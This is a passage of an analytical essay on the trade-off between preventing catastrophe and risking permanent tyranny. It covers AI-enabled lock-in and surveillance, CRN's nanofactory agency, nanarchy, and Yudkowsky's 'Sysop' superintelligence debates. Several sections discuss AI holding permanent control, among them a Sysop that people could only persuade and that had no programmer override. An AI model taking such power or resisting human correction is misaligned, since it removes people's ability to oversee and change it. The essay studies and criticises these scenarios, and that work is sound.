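| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

He admits that these are guesses, and offers them because a number is easier to argue with than a word like "serious." They are hard to reconcile. If a single world government carries a 25 percent risk and the overall risk is 5 percent, the chance of a single world government can be at most about 20 percent. Yet elsewhere in the chapter he writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than half, the overall risk should be above 12 percent. By his estimates, merging every country into one would still make lasting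 tyranny 250 times as likely as keeping the present number.

Caplan was not very frightened by his own estimate. In a 2008 Econlib post, he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility, and that readers who feared for their own futures were taking him too seriously.

### What advanced AI adds

Caplan's chapter is mostly about biology and politics, while later writers have concentrated on AI. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of past regimes to outside rivals, internal resistance and failed successions. It argues that AI could help a dictator against all three.

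Every tyrant so far has needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can be lazy or disloyal, and a government that depends on its people's work has some reason to keep them alive and productive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this dependence has always limited how far states could pursue their own interests, and that an AI-powered state might escape the limit. Autonomous weapons would replace the soldiers. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), AI could also let a very small group watch and control a population without millions of willing officials.

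Those functionaries have been a weak point even in states with plenty of cameras. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) reports Han Zhang's observation that information alone does not stop a protest. Local police and neighborhood workers have to act on it, and governments used to have little idea whether these people were patrolling. Zhang uses the term "two-layer panopticon" for watching the agents as well as the citizens.

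AI also greatly reduces the labor needed to understand what a state records. A person who listens for eight hours a day can follow only half of someone else's waking life, so a government using human listeners would need two for every person it followed. Software that understands speech and text removes this limit. It could search everything officials say and write for the hidden doubters whom Caplan thought surveillance would miss.

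Succession would change the most. A dictator could direct an AI to pursue certain goals after his death and give it control of the army and the police. The AI would not grow old, and he could arrange for it to move to new hardware as the old wore out. Digital error correction could keep its goals the same. Suppose the system keeps three copies of its instructions and regularly compares them, correcting any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place between checks, the chance that two copies are wrong there is about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce that chance further.

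*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries because people can copy them unchanged. A constitution still needs judges and officials, who may reinterpret it or ignore it. AIs serving a world government could be permanently loyal in a way that human supporters are not, so its constitution might last for an extremely long time. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals, and to run institutions that competently pursue them, for millions of years or more.

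For the next century, 80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 25 percent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 0.3 percent. Caplan's 5 percent, spread evenly over a thousand years, comes to about 0.5 percent a century, which is close even though his reasoning is different. The estimate for success is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. If one controller already held a decisive monopoly, that resistance would be much weaker.

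### Does surveillance keep regimes in power?

China's use of facial recognition provides some evidence. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about 3 million government contracts. They found that after unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province), police there bought more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

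Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so comparing places with and without it would be misleading. The researchers used the weather instead. When there is already unrest elsewhere in China, certain weather conditions, based on factors such as thunder, rain and visibility, make unrest more likely in a prefecture. The researchers found that the same conditions led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. An increase in police AI of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely prefectures differ) cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. When the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, a similar increase cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

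The estimate for AI is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. It also measures local unrest in a country whose government was already secure, and Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI. If Caplan is right that such regimes change from the top, fewer protests may do little to make them last.

Two other results in the study bear more directly on whether power could become permanent. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs, so the state was already relying on fewer people in the street. The companies that supplied the AI also produced about 49 percent more software, including products for commercial customers, within two years of winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest. In this industry, repression funded technological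 progress, contrary to the assumption in Caplan's dilemma that repression makes a country fall behind. However, China was trading with the world and learning from it at the time, so the result does not show that a closed country could do the same.

Newer work suggests that democracies face this danger too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems in different kinds of states and finds that centralized data, too much reliance on automation and gaps in oversight are among the features that help authoritarian control in all of them. The systems did not have to be especially advanced or accurate to have this effect. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) notes that visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately after news of American internet surveillance broke in June 2013, although reading them had not become more dangerous.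 A monopoly first held by a democracy might therefore start with many of the tools and habits that a later tyrant would need.

### Reasons to doubt that it would last

Some researchers doubt that AI works as well for dictators as these arguments assume. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that AI's political effects depend heavily on a country's institutions and civil society. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, focuses on the software's mistakes. When it wrongly flags innocent people, it creates grievances and shows people that obedience doesn't guarantee safety. If officials tune it to raise fewer false alarms, it misses real opponents, and leaders think they are safer than they are. Frightened people also censor themselves, which hides their opinions from the rulers.

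These are good reasons to expect AI to make today's dictatorships less secure than their rulers hope. The reasons apply less strongly to a world government with far better AI than anyone else, because it would make fewer mistakes, and the people it wronged would have no foreign government to help them and no army to join.

Keeping an AI's goals fixed may be harder than copying them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems would not help it trample on other countries. It notes that AI systems help to build their successors, so a guarantee about one system means little unless it carries over to the next. Steering one system reliably is already difficult, and steering many generations of them would presumably be harder. A dictator who relied on AI to solve the succession problem would face this difficulty each time the AI was replaced.

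The ruler could avoid this by forbidding any new AI. The resulting stagnation would be fatal in a competitive world, but Caplan's world government could survive it. The ruler would then be stuck with whatever mistakes he had made, because correcting an AI requires being able to change its goals. Even an exact copy of his instructions would not settle how to apply them to situations he never imagined. Such a system might fail, or it might stay in power for a very long time while doing something nobody wanted.

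Caplan also doubts that anyone could get so far ahead. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* had suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in something like nanotechnology or AI to subdue the others. Caplan replied that modern communications make it very unlikely that a country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. The brief American atomic monopoly supports him. But if AI improves fast enough, as in Bostrom's example of the two projects, a lead of a few months might be enough. If Caplan is right, nobody could hold a monopoly long enough to protect the world either.

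Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is thin. The blogger Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* he called his own treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy."

### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Both sides need to compare two dangers. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe without a monopoly, and *r* the share of that chance that a monopoly would remove. Let *q* be the chance that the monopoly becomes a permanent tyranny, and *d* the share of the future's value that the tyranny would destroy. Suppose the catastrophe would destroy all of that value.

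Without a monopoly, the expected loss is *p*. With one, it is *p* × (1 − *r*) from the catastrophes that the monopoly fails to prevent, plus *q* × *d* from tyranny. The monopoly has the lower expected loss if *p* × *r* is greater than *q* × *d*.

In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe (*p*) is 10 percent, a monopoly removes 80 percent of that risk (*r*), and a tyranny destroys 90 percent of the future's value. The benefit of the monopoly, *p* × *r*, is then 8 percent.

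| Chance of permanent tyranny (*q*) | Expected loss (*q* × *d*) | Is the monopoly justified? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | Yes |
| 8% | 7.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 9% | No |
| 25% | 22.5% | No |

The monopoly is worth supporting only if the chance of tyranny is below about 8.9 percent, but nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 8 percent from 10 percent.

Caplan's 25 percent estimate, for a world with only one country, fits *q* better than his 5 percent estimate, which includes all the futures in which no world government ever forms. But the 25 percent refers to a tyranny that lasts at least a thousand years, which may be far from permanent. If civilization would otherwise last a million years, and each year matters equally, a thousand-year tyranny destroys at most 0.1 percent of the future's value. Even a 25 percent chance of it then reduces the future's expected value by only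 0.025 percent, and the monopoly is easily justified. The case against a monopoly on these terms depends on the tyranny lasting for a large part of the future, which is why the technical arguments about lock-in matter so much. But Caplan also suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If it were bad enough to make *d* equal to 2, a 4 percent chance of it would cancel the benefit.

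Civilization might recover from a catastrophe at Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which is the death of 15 percent of humanity. If the catastrophe destroyed only a tenth of the future's value, the benefit in the example would fall from 8 percent to 0.8 percent, and a 1 percent chance of permanent tyranny would outweigh it.

The formula also ignores the chance that a permanent tyranny would arise without a monopoly set up to prevent catastrophe. It should count only the risk that the monopoly adds. If that chance is 3 percent, a monopoly with a 10 percent risk adds 7 points, which reduces the expected loss to 6.3 percent and changes the answer in the table back to yes. Bostrom made a similar point when he suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Subtracting this baseline risk makes little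 difference with Caplan's figures, because he puts it at only 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not fall.

The values of *r* and *q* also depend on each other, because the powers that make a monopoly good at preventing catastrophes make it easier to abuse. For example, a limited system might remove half of the risk with a 3 percent chance of tyranny, while a stronger one might remove 90 percent with a 10 percent chance. With the other figures unchanged, the limited system has a net benefit of 2.3 percent, and the stronger one has none. A monopoly that became a tyranny might also get worse at preventing catastrophes. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news.

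The formula also omits what people could lose even if the monopoly never became a tyranny, such as their privacy, or their lives in a war to establish it. It compares the monopoly only with doing nothing, although cheaper and less dangerous protections might remove much of the same risk. The people best placed to estimate *q* may also be the ones who expect to be in charge.

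## An international agency in control of nanotechnology

Futurists first argued in detail about who should control a decisive technology when they considered molecular nanotechnology. Writers had worried since the 1910s that self-replicating machines might get out of control. According to the survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler was the first to discuss safeguards for molecular ones, in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In 2002 Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded a small think tank, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), which proposed an international agency to control the technology.

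### Why a week's lead might be enough

CRN's plan was about the nanofactory, a hypothetical tabletop machine that builds products, including more nanofactories, molecule by molecule. According to *Nanofactory*, a web page on the proposed design, the machine would need electricity, cooling and a simple hydrocarbon such as natural gas or propane. Treder thought the materials for a new nanofactory might cost only a few dollars. He spoke about the machine at a workshop in Vermont in July 2005, where the transhumanists Max More and James Hughes also spoke. Hughes, Mulhall and colleagues (2006) published the talks in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*.

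Treder assumed that a nanofactory could make a copy of itself in a day. One factory would then become about a billion in 30 days. If a rival started a week later and doubled at the same rate, the leader would always have 128 times as many factories. With a month's lead, it would have about a billion times as many. Treder concluded that any nation, company or individual with a monopoly on the technology could soon "literally rule the world."

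The doubling could not go on for long. If each factory weighed a kilogram, within six weeks the factories would contain about as much carbon as all the natural gas the world produces in a year. The leader would run short of materials or power well before that, and the rival could start to catch up. A week's lead would therefore be decisive only if the leader used it quickly to stop the rival from building more.

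Treder also expected an unstable arms race. The nuclear arms race stabilized once each side could destroy the other, but with nanofactories a country might multiply its weapons many times within days. He thought no country could protect itself by banning the machines, because someone could smuggle in a nanofactory the size of a penny and use it to build larger ones. He therefore wanted global rules.

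### Drexler's leading force and active shields

Drexler had considered the same problem during the Cold War. He feared an accident, known as "gray goo," in which tiny machines would copy themselves in the open and consume living things. He also feared that a state with replicating machines could arm itself very quickly and would no longer depend on its people's labor.

He did not think that stopping the research would work. If the democracies alone stopped, a more ruthless government would develop the technology first, and a worldwide ban would be very hard to verify. He wanted the democracies to cooperate and stay ahead as the "leading force," and to use their lead to prepare a defense. He expected a defense to take longer to develop than a weapon, because it would have to deal with every kind of dangerous replicator. In the meantime, researchers could run their experiments inside sealed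 laboratories about the size of a thumb. If anyone tried to open one, it would destroy its contents, so only information could get out.

Drexler called the defense an "active shield." It would consist of nanomachines that found and destroyed dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells attack germs. He hoped engineers could design these machines to be usable only for defense. In Nanotechnology Now (2004), a novelist who had written about nanotechnology called the idea "seemingly suicidal," although he admitted he had struggled to think of a better one. A shield that can destroy any dangerous machine anywhere is itself a powerful weapon, and its safety depends on how its designers define "dangerous."

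Later supporters of active shields share this worry. *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, the nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, acknowledges a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover." It proposes that many parties run parts of the shield and that the parts watch one another. If one part went rogue, the others together would be strong enough to stop it.

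The parties would still have to get such a system running without starting a war. If one side seemed about to finish its shield first, the others might attack before the shield was ready. Engineers could probably simulate nanomachines long before they could build them, which would give them time to work on safety. But they could also finish their designs before building became possible, so the first side to succeed could deploy its shield very suddenly. Foresight Institute says it has "no simple answer to this problem."

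Drexler's leading force would have faced the same difficulty. The democracies would have had to extend their shield over the Soviet Union or leave a large part of the world unprotected. In 1946, Soviet leaders had refused to let international inspectors look freely around their country, and they would hardly have welcomed foreign machines that could destroy things there.

### The nanofactory plan

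CRN wanted an international agency to do the work that Drexler had given to the democracies. In papers from 2003 onward, Phoenix and Treder proposed that a single international program develop the first nanofactory and use it to make a restricted version for everyone else. The restricted factory would be sealed and would stop working if anyone tampered with it. Its users could design products only from ready-made blocks, which would be tiny but too large for building new molecular machinery. Before making anything, the factory would check with a central authority that the product was approved.

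Phoenix and Treder hoped that these factories would be good enough for nearly everyone. If people could make cheap computers, medical equipment and water filters at home, few of them would pay for an illegal factory or try to develop their own.

*Irresponsible Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2006) listed CRN's aims, which included forestalling a new arms race and preventing a monopoly by "one nation, one bloc of nations, or one multinational corporation." A shared program was supposed to do both, because countries that developed the technology together would have no reason to race and no single country would own the result. CRN also wanted to share the benefits widely and avoid a "nano-divide" between rich and poor.

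The agency would have to satisfy people with very different aims. Jane Jacobs distinguished the morals of guardians, such as governments and police, from those of commerce. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) added a third group, people who want information to be free. Treder warned that any group whose interests the rules ignored would find a way to break them. In CRN's 2003 press release, *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology*, Phoenix said that people must be able to invent something "and even to give it away," but that this had to be balanced against commercial interests and security.

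According to the same press release, no existing body could do the job, and creating one might take twenty years. But Phoenix had recently forecast that the technology would almost certainly arrive within thirty years, and perhaps in as little as ten, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) quotes CRN as saying that designing the agency properly would be "extremely difficult" and that putting the design into practice would be even harder.

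The seals would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose a billion households own restricted factories, and each year one owner in ten million removes the restrictions. That makes 100 unrestricted factories a year, any of which could copy itself. The agency would have to find each one within days. It would also have to watch governments, since a restricted factory would not satisfy a country that wanted weapons. The plan therefore needs much of the surveillance that Bostrom later described, at least until someone invents a good defense.

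### The agency's own monopoly

If the plan worked, only the agency could build whatever it wanted. It could make weapons while denying them to everyone else. Once countries relied on nanofactories for most of their goods, the agency could also punish a government by withdrawing approval for products that country's people needed. It could control nearly everything people make, whereas the Atomic Development Authority would have controlled only bombs and nuclear fuel.

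Phoenix himself worried about this, recognizing that the agency would have near-absolute power and must not become corrupt. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix include "worldwide oppressive governance" among the dangers of molecular manufacturing. IEET's *A Time to Prepare*, which draws on CRN's analysis, says that a nanofactory could make enough networked cameras for governments to watch everyone, for about a million dollars. It also warns that attempts to control the technology might lead to abusive restrictions.

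CRN wanted a "single, trustworthy, international administration," but it had no proven way to keep it trustworthy. Spreading the agency's factories over many countries, as the 1946 plan would have done with atomic plants, would be a poor safeguard. If the agency kept one unrestricted factory in each of ten countries, and one country seized its factory and started copying it, the other nine would have to respond almost immediately, because if the number of factories doubled daily, the first country would have 128 after a week and the others would still have nine between them.

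Foresight Institute gives further reasons to distrust any central body with this much power. The job would attract people who wanted power, and even honest officials could be threatened or blackmailed. Countries that expected to lose their independence might attack before the body was strong enough to stop them. The institute also cites Robin Hanson's argument that if a world government made a suicidal mistake, it could take the whole of civilization with it, whereas today other countries could carry on.

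CRN's best reply is that the alternatives might be worse. If nanotechnology is coming anyway, and an arms race would probably end in war or in one country's victory, then an international agency at least gives many countries a say in how it is used. This is a good argument against allowing a race, but it does not show that the agency would stay under its members' control once it was stronger than all of them.

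Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the Potential for Global Governance*, gave two reasons for cautious optimism. Policy advisers were asking for more study of the risks of ordinary nanoscale materials, and more people were accepting that the world had a "Responsibility to Protect" civilians from their own governments. Burma's generals were then blocking aid after a natural disaster, and there was serious talk of an invasion with United Nations approval, but none took place. Safety rules for ordinary materials also fall far short of an agency that can overrule governments. Treder acknowledged that such an agency might not be necessary.

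### Freitas's question

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, asked whether a system that stops terrorists would also stop people from resisting tyrants. A nanofactory's restrictions would apply to the product, and a rifle is the same product whether its owner plans a massacre or a revolt against a dictator. An exception for justified revolts would not help much, because the agency would decide which revolts were justified and would be very unlikely to approve one against itself.

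At the workshop, Hughes used the crossbow to argue that people can use a technology in ways its makers did not intend. He said that its inventors meant it for knights to use against peasants, but that it proved even more useful to peasants fighting knights. This could happen only because peasants were able to get crossbows, which CRN's factories would not have made.

The technology that made armed resistance impossible would also weaken peaceful resistance. A disarmed public could still use strikes and mass protests, which many successful revolts have relied on instead of weapons, but these would have less effect on a government with nanofactories because it would need fewer workers and perhaps fewer soldiers.

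This is not a decisive argument for leaving weapons unrestricted. If anyone could make a weapon that killed millions, a tyrant's opponents would have it, but so would the tyrant and everyone else. Freitas's question is hardest to answer for smaller weapons, which a resistance movement could use without endangering civilization. An agency could reduce the problem by blocking only weapons of mass destruction, although many small weapons made quickly might be as dangerous as one large one.

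### More and Hughes on regulation

Max More objected to regulators as well as to tyrants. He led the Extropy Institute, a group of mostly libertarian transhumanists, and argued that good social order can arise without a central planner. In his workshop paper he criticized the precautionary principle, under which authorities may stop an activity that threatens serious harm even without proof that it causes any. He proposed instead a "proactionary principle", which begins, "Freedom to innovate technologically is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity." Under this principle, decision-makers should count the benefits lost through a restriction as carefully as the harms it prevents, and choose measures in proportion to the probability and size of those harms.

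More believed that regulators would be too strict because they may lose their jobs if they approve a product that hurts people, but hardly anyone notices if they block one that would have saved lives. His example of a harmful approval was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. It was a poor example because the US Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug, which spared most American families. The incentive he described is real, though, and a central office that had to approve every product in the world would have it too.

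More made two other points that apply directly to CRN's plan: terrorists would not submit their devices for approval, and global rules might impose the strictest country's policy on everybody. The first point is weaker than it looks, because terrorists' factories would be unable to make an unapproved device. The objection holds only if they could get an unrestricted factory. The second point is stronger, because a single world authority would prevent people in other countries from trying a useful product that one country had banned and showing that the ban was a mistake.

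The proactionary principle does not rule out strict controls. If a mistake with nanofactories could kill billions, proportionate measures might be very severe. Max More also valued learning by experiment, which works only if people survive their mistakes. He and CRN therefore disagreed less about principle than about how likely a catastrophe was and whether an agency could prevent it.

Hughes wanted transhumanists to accept government. He argued for a "democratic transhumanism" that valued solidarity as well as liberty and saw a legitimate role for regulation. He wanted people in places like Somalia to have the same life-extending medicine and implants as people in rich countries, and he did not trust markets alone to provide them. He also favored stronger global institutions, answerable to the public, to regulate the most dangerous technologies. He said he would welcome an alternative to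 the state that did its work better.

Democratic control would answer some of More's objections, because voters could complain if the agency blocked a useful product. It is a less convincing answer to Phoenix's worry, because voters can dismiss an official only if the police and the army will enforce the result, and an agency with unrestricted nanofactories could equip its own force. Democracy would be a better safeguard if other institutions kept enough power to enforce an election against the agency, but then the agency's monopoly would be incomplete.

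### Nanofactories do not exist

As of 2026, nobody has built a nanofactory. In 2008 Treder wrote that the debate over whether one was possible seemed to be "largely over." One of the main skeptics, the chemist Richard Smalley, had died in 2005. The earliest date in Phoenix's 2003 forecast passed more than a decade ago, and Foresight Institute now describes nanotechnology of this kind as "likely still many years off."

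CRN's plan is therefore not urgent. There is no reason to build a world agency for a machine that may never exist, and nobody knows whether its seals would work. The estimate of how fast a lead would grow also depends on the assumption that a factory could copy itself in a day. If copying took a year, a week's lead would give the leader only about 1 percent more factories.

The political argument extends beyond nanofactories to any technology that helps make more of itself, since such a technology could turn a small lead into a large one. AI that improves AI is the example people now worry about most. An agency that kept such a technology from everyone else would still have it, so Phoenix's worry about corruption would apply. Freitas's question also applies to Bostrom's freedom tag, since a camera that records people preparing a terrorist attack would also record people preparing to overthrow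 a dictator.

### Nanarchy

One possible answer to the danger of corrupt officials is "nanarchy," law enforcement by nanomachines or robots that no human controls. *Nanotechnology Glossary N* (2008) credits the word to the computer scientist Mark S. Miller. It also lists "nanarchist," which Eli Brandt used in October 1991 with almost the opposite meaning, for someone who gets around government control to use nanotechnology.

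Miller (2001), in a definition on a science-fiction website, describes societies governed by machines that their inhabitants do not control. People usually set up such a system deliberately, for security or to prevent accidents. The machines enforce certain policies and stop anyone from overthrowing them or from changing their programming except through allowed channels.

Nobody could bribe or frighten such machines, and they would have no ambitions of their own. They would also avoid Caplan's succession problem. But people have to write the initial rules, and while they do, they hold all the power that nanarchy is supposed to keep out of human hands. If they make a mistake, it can be corrected only through the channels those rules allow. If the rules are easy to change, a determined group could capture the system, but if they are hard to change, the mistake might be permanent.

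Human enforcers can also refuse an order. Foresight Institute, in a book that Miller co-wrote, calls this friction "critical to our safety" and points out that automatic enforcement lacks it. Machines would carry out a bad rule as reliably as a good one, and protesters could not win them over. The book's system of shields that monitor one another is partly meant to restore some of this friction.

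Nanarchy originally relied on nanomachines, but larger robots could enforce laws too. The book cites a 2020 drone strike in Libya as one with no human in control, though the United Nations report on the fighting there left this unclear. A drone that attacks by itself is still far from a machine government, because it can follow a fixed rule but cannot tell whether the rule makes sense in a situation its programmers never imagined. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario gave the job of enforcement to a friendly superintelligence that could make that judgment.

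## A friendly superintelligence as the guardian of rights

Yudkowsky was a young AI theorist, and by 2001 he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that hoped to build such a machine. He defended the idea on the mailing list of the Extropians, transhumanists centered in California. They were an unlikely audience because the vast majority, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government.

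Max More and a friend printed 50 copies of the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, and the mailing list followed in 1991. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the physical tendency toward disorder. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalls that two graduate students with no money started the Extropy Institute, and names Robin Hanson among its members. The Extropians hoped to stop aging and to "upload" their minds into computers. The Observer (1995) summed up their attitude to the hole in the ozone layer as "Don't worry. We'll fix it." In *Re: Extropian Principles* (2001), Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist who became one of the Sysop's main critics, quotes the group's official principles, which included "Open Society" and "Self-Direction."

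Yudkowsky shared the group's politics. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky traced them partly to his childhood, when his loving parents did harm by trying to run his life. Even so, he came to think that everyone's freedom would depend on a single machine.

### A peace treaty among superintelligences

In March 2000 Yudkowsky argued with a list member called den Otter, who wanted to upload himself and become a superintelligence instead of trusting one. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked what would happen if a thousand people did the same. He expected attack to be easier than defense, so they would fight until one owned the solar system. He thought the prize was hardly worth the fight, because nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass. In his view, the thousand would do better to build a machine that shared out the resources equally and stopped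 them from harming one another.

In his next message, a few hours later, Yudkowsky put numbers on the choice. Each of the thousand would have a 0.1 percent chance of winning the war, while the machine might have a 30 percent chance of working. The 30 percent was a guess, but even a 1 percent chance would be ten times better than fighting. The weak premise is that the war would leave only one survivor. If good defenses let half the contestants survive, each would be safer relying on those defenses than on the machine.

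Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop, and how people on the list would react if a government proposed putting a chip in everyone to stop them from harming each other. Yudkowsky replied that humans could not run such a scheme because evolution had made them corruptible, but that an AI need not have this flaw. He had considered giving the programmers an override but decided that the anxiety it would cause was worse than the danger of not having one. His argument about evolution answers the worry about corruption better than the worry about mistakes. Both men thought at the time that an advanced AI's motives were a "coinflip," and an AI with the wrong goals could be deadly without any love of power.

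### How the Sysop would work

A sysop, or system operator, is the person in charge of a shared computer. Yudkowsky's Sysop would be an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People would own their share of the matter, including "computronium," which is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. But they would control it through the Sysop's interface, much as a program on an ordinary computer opens files through the operating system. If someone requested an action that violated another citizen's rights, the interface would return an error instead of carrying it out.

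*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives the example of a person who can do anything with his own matter except turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house. He might not notice the Sysop's interface until he tried. Under the Sysop the crime would fail, whereas Bostrom's freedom tag would call the police when a person seemed to be preparing one.

Yudkowsky also sketched how the Sysop might come to power. A friendly AI would develop nanotechnology, turn itself into the Sysop, and spread its machines over the Earth. It would then offer each person a choice between staying on Earth and uploading, with a share of one six-billionth of the solar system. Someone who doubled his copies every second would have more than 8 billion of them after 33 seconds, and if each copy could claim a new share, everyone would soon be poor. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who created a new citizen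 should have to give it enough matter to live on. Equal shares and the rule about new citizens are political choices, and the Sysop would have to enforce them along with the laws against violence. A libertarian who thinks unclaimed land belongs to whoever first uses it might reject equal shares.

He considered having many independent guardians instead of one, as in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where trillions of uploaded people live in separate computers called polises. He thought such a world would not last, because if new superintelligences kept appearing, one would eventually be an aggressor. If one in a hundred were aggressive, the chance of finding no aggressor would be about 37 percent among the first hundred and less than 1 percent among the first five hundred. Perfect defenses would stop an aggressor, but they would also protect a "hell polis," whose rulers could torture trillions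 of people without outside interference.

The argument about cards assumes that the existing superintelligences could not join forces against a newcomer. The hell polis is harder to dismiss, but preventing it makes the Sysop far more intrusive. The Sysop could stop people from shooting at each other by checking only what crossed the edge of their property, but to stop torture inside a private computer, it would have to understand everything the computer was doing.

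### The standing challenge

In *Sysop vs. Liberty* (March 2001), Gordon Worley objected that the Sysop would tell him what he could not do with his own computronium, made by his own nanobots. He blamed most of the problems in history on people trying to control resources that belonged to others, and he thought superintelligent beings would be clever and fast enough to make anarchy work. He preferred living free at the risk of destruction to living in a cage that was safe from nearly everything, but thought either would be better than the present, which he called "a cage with sharp spikes sticking inwards."

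Yudkowsky thought that a Sysop would not reduce anyone's freedom. In what he called a Standing Challenge, he asked such critics for a specific example of something that people ought to be free to do and that a Sysop would forbid. Full control of one's nanobots did not count, because critics had to say what they wanted to do with the nanobots.

Several people on the list tried to answer that day. In the same thread, Bradbury (2001) proposed making a conscious girlfriend who would have a built-in memory of agreeing to take herself apart after 24 hours, and would then do so. Justin Corwin, whom Yudkowsky (2001) quotes in his reply, wanted to simulate minds of roughly human intelligence to study a point in game theory. Most of them would get hurt, and at the end he would delete them all to reuse the matter.

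Yudkowsky replied that Corwin's minds would be citizens, and asked how Corwin would like to find out that he was himself a simulation without rights. He said Corwin would have to study the problem without creating anybody. He was less certain about Bradbury's plan, which he called "probably child abuse." But he imagined that a woman somewhere might have freely come to accept that others could copy, alter and erase her for their pleasure, in which case Bradbury could borrow a copy of her.

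Few people would regret losing the freedom to do what Corwin and Bradbury described. But the Sysop would also have to decide who counts as a citizen and what counts as consent in disputed cases. If it decided that pigs were citizens, for example, farmers could no longer slaughter them. Emlyn, a list member, pointed out that nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid. Yudkowsky replied that the question was how far people expected it to decide correctly. This is reasonable, but it greatly weakens the challenge to name an act the Sysop would wrongly forbid, since critics may fail only because they cannot predict its decisions.

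Fehlinger (2001) gave the best answer in the thread. To keep control, the Sysop would have to be able to outwit any group of its clients, so it would have to keep growing as they did, perhaps forever. Over that time it might change in ways nobody had foreseen. He therefore asked whether a person could leave for a universe without a Sysop, whether two friends could go together, and whether everyone could agree to leave the Sysop behind.

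Yudkowsky replied to Fehlinger that the Sysop would be a friendly superintelligence that had concluded that people needed a Sysop, and that it would change its mind if the arrangement failed badly enough. People could then leave, even if that let torture back into the universe. But a Sysop that had drifted might not notice that it had failed. Minutes earlier, Yudkowsky had told Corwin that running away would not work either. A starship would be made of matter from the solar system, all of which the Sysop would control, and the Sysop would also control anything the crew built with the ship's tools when they arrived.

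Two friends who leave together harm nobody by going, so Fehlinger seems to have met the challenge. Yudkowsky could answer that they might later create victims whom no one could rescue. That danger is real, but the Sysop would then restrict people for something they had not tried to do and might never do.

### Reason's paradox

The argument started again in August 2001, when list members were discussing whether a libertarian society could exist. A member using the name Reason thought it could not, because somebody would have to coerce everyone who wanted to set up a different kind of society. Brian Atkins, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Singularity Institute, suggested that the Sysop might solve the problem. Reason (2001) replied in *RE: Stem Cell Debate* that this was the same coercion carried out by technology. In a second message, Reason added that people who are not free to destroy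 their society do not live in a truly libertarian one.

Atkins (2001), in *Re: Stem Cell Debate*, answered that the Sysop would coerce only people who were trying to coerce others. Everyone else could live as they liked and set up governments with anyone willing. Most libertarians would accept this, because they object to starting violence, not to self-defense. By their definition, a society that stops a coup has not taken away anyone's liberty. Reason's paradox depends on a broader idea of freedom that includes the freedom to enslave people.

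However, people might want to end the Sysop's rule without enslaving anybody. Suppose everyone alive agreed to switch it off and look after themselves. Atkins wrote that they could do so if they convinced the Sysop that this was the friendliest course. In another message, *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, Atkins (2001) compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what develops on top of it. But Americans can amend their Constitution with enough votes in Congress and the states, whereas the Sysop's subjects could only try to persuade it. They might do as they pleased every day and still depend on its permission, so some philosophers would say they were not free.

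### Could the Sysop recognize every danger?

Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, doubted that any guardian could do the job. He argued that some threats are probably undecidable, which means that no finite amount of computing can determine whether they are dangerous.

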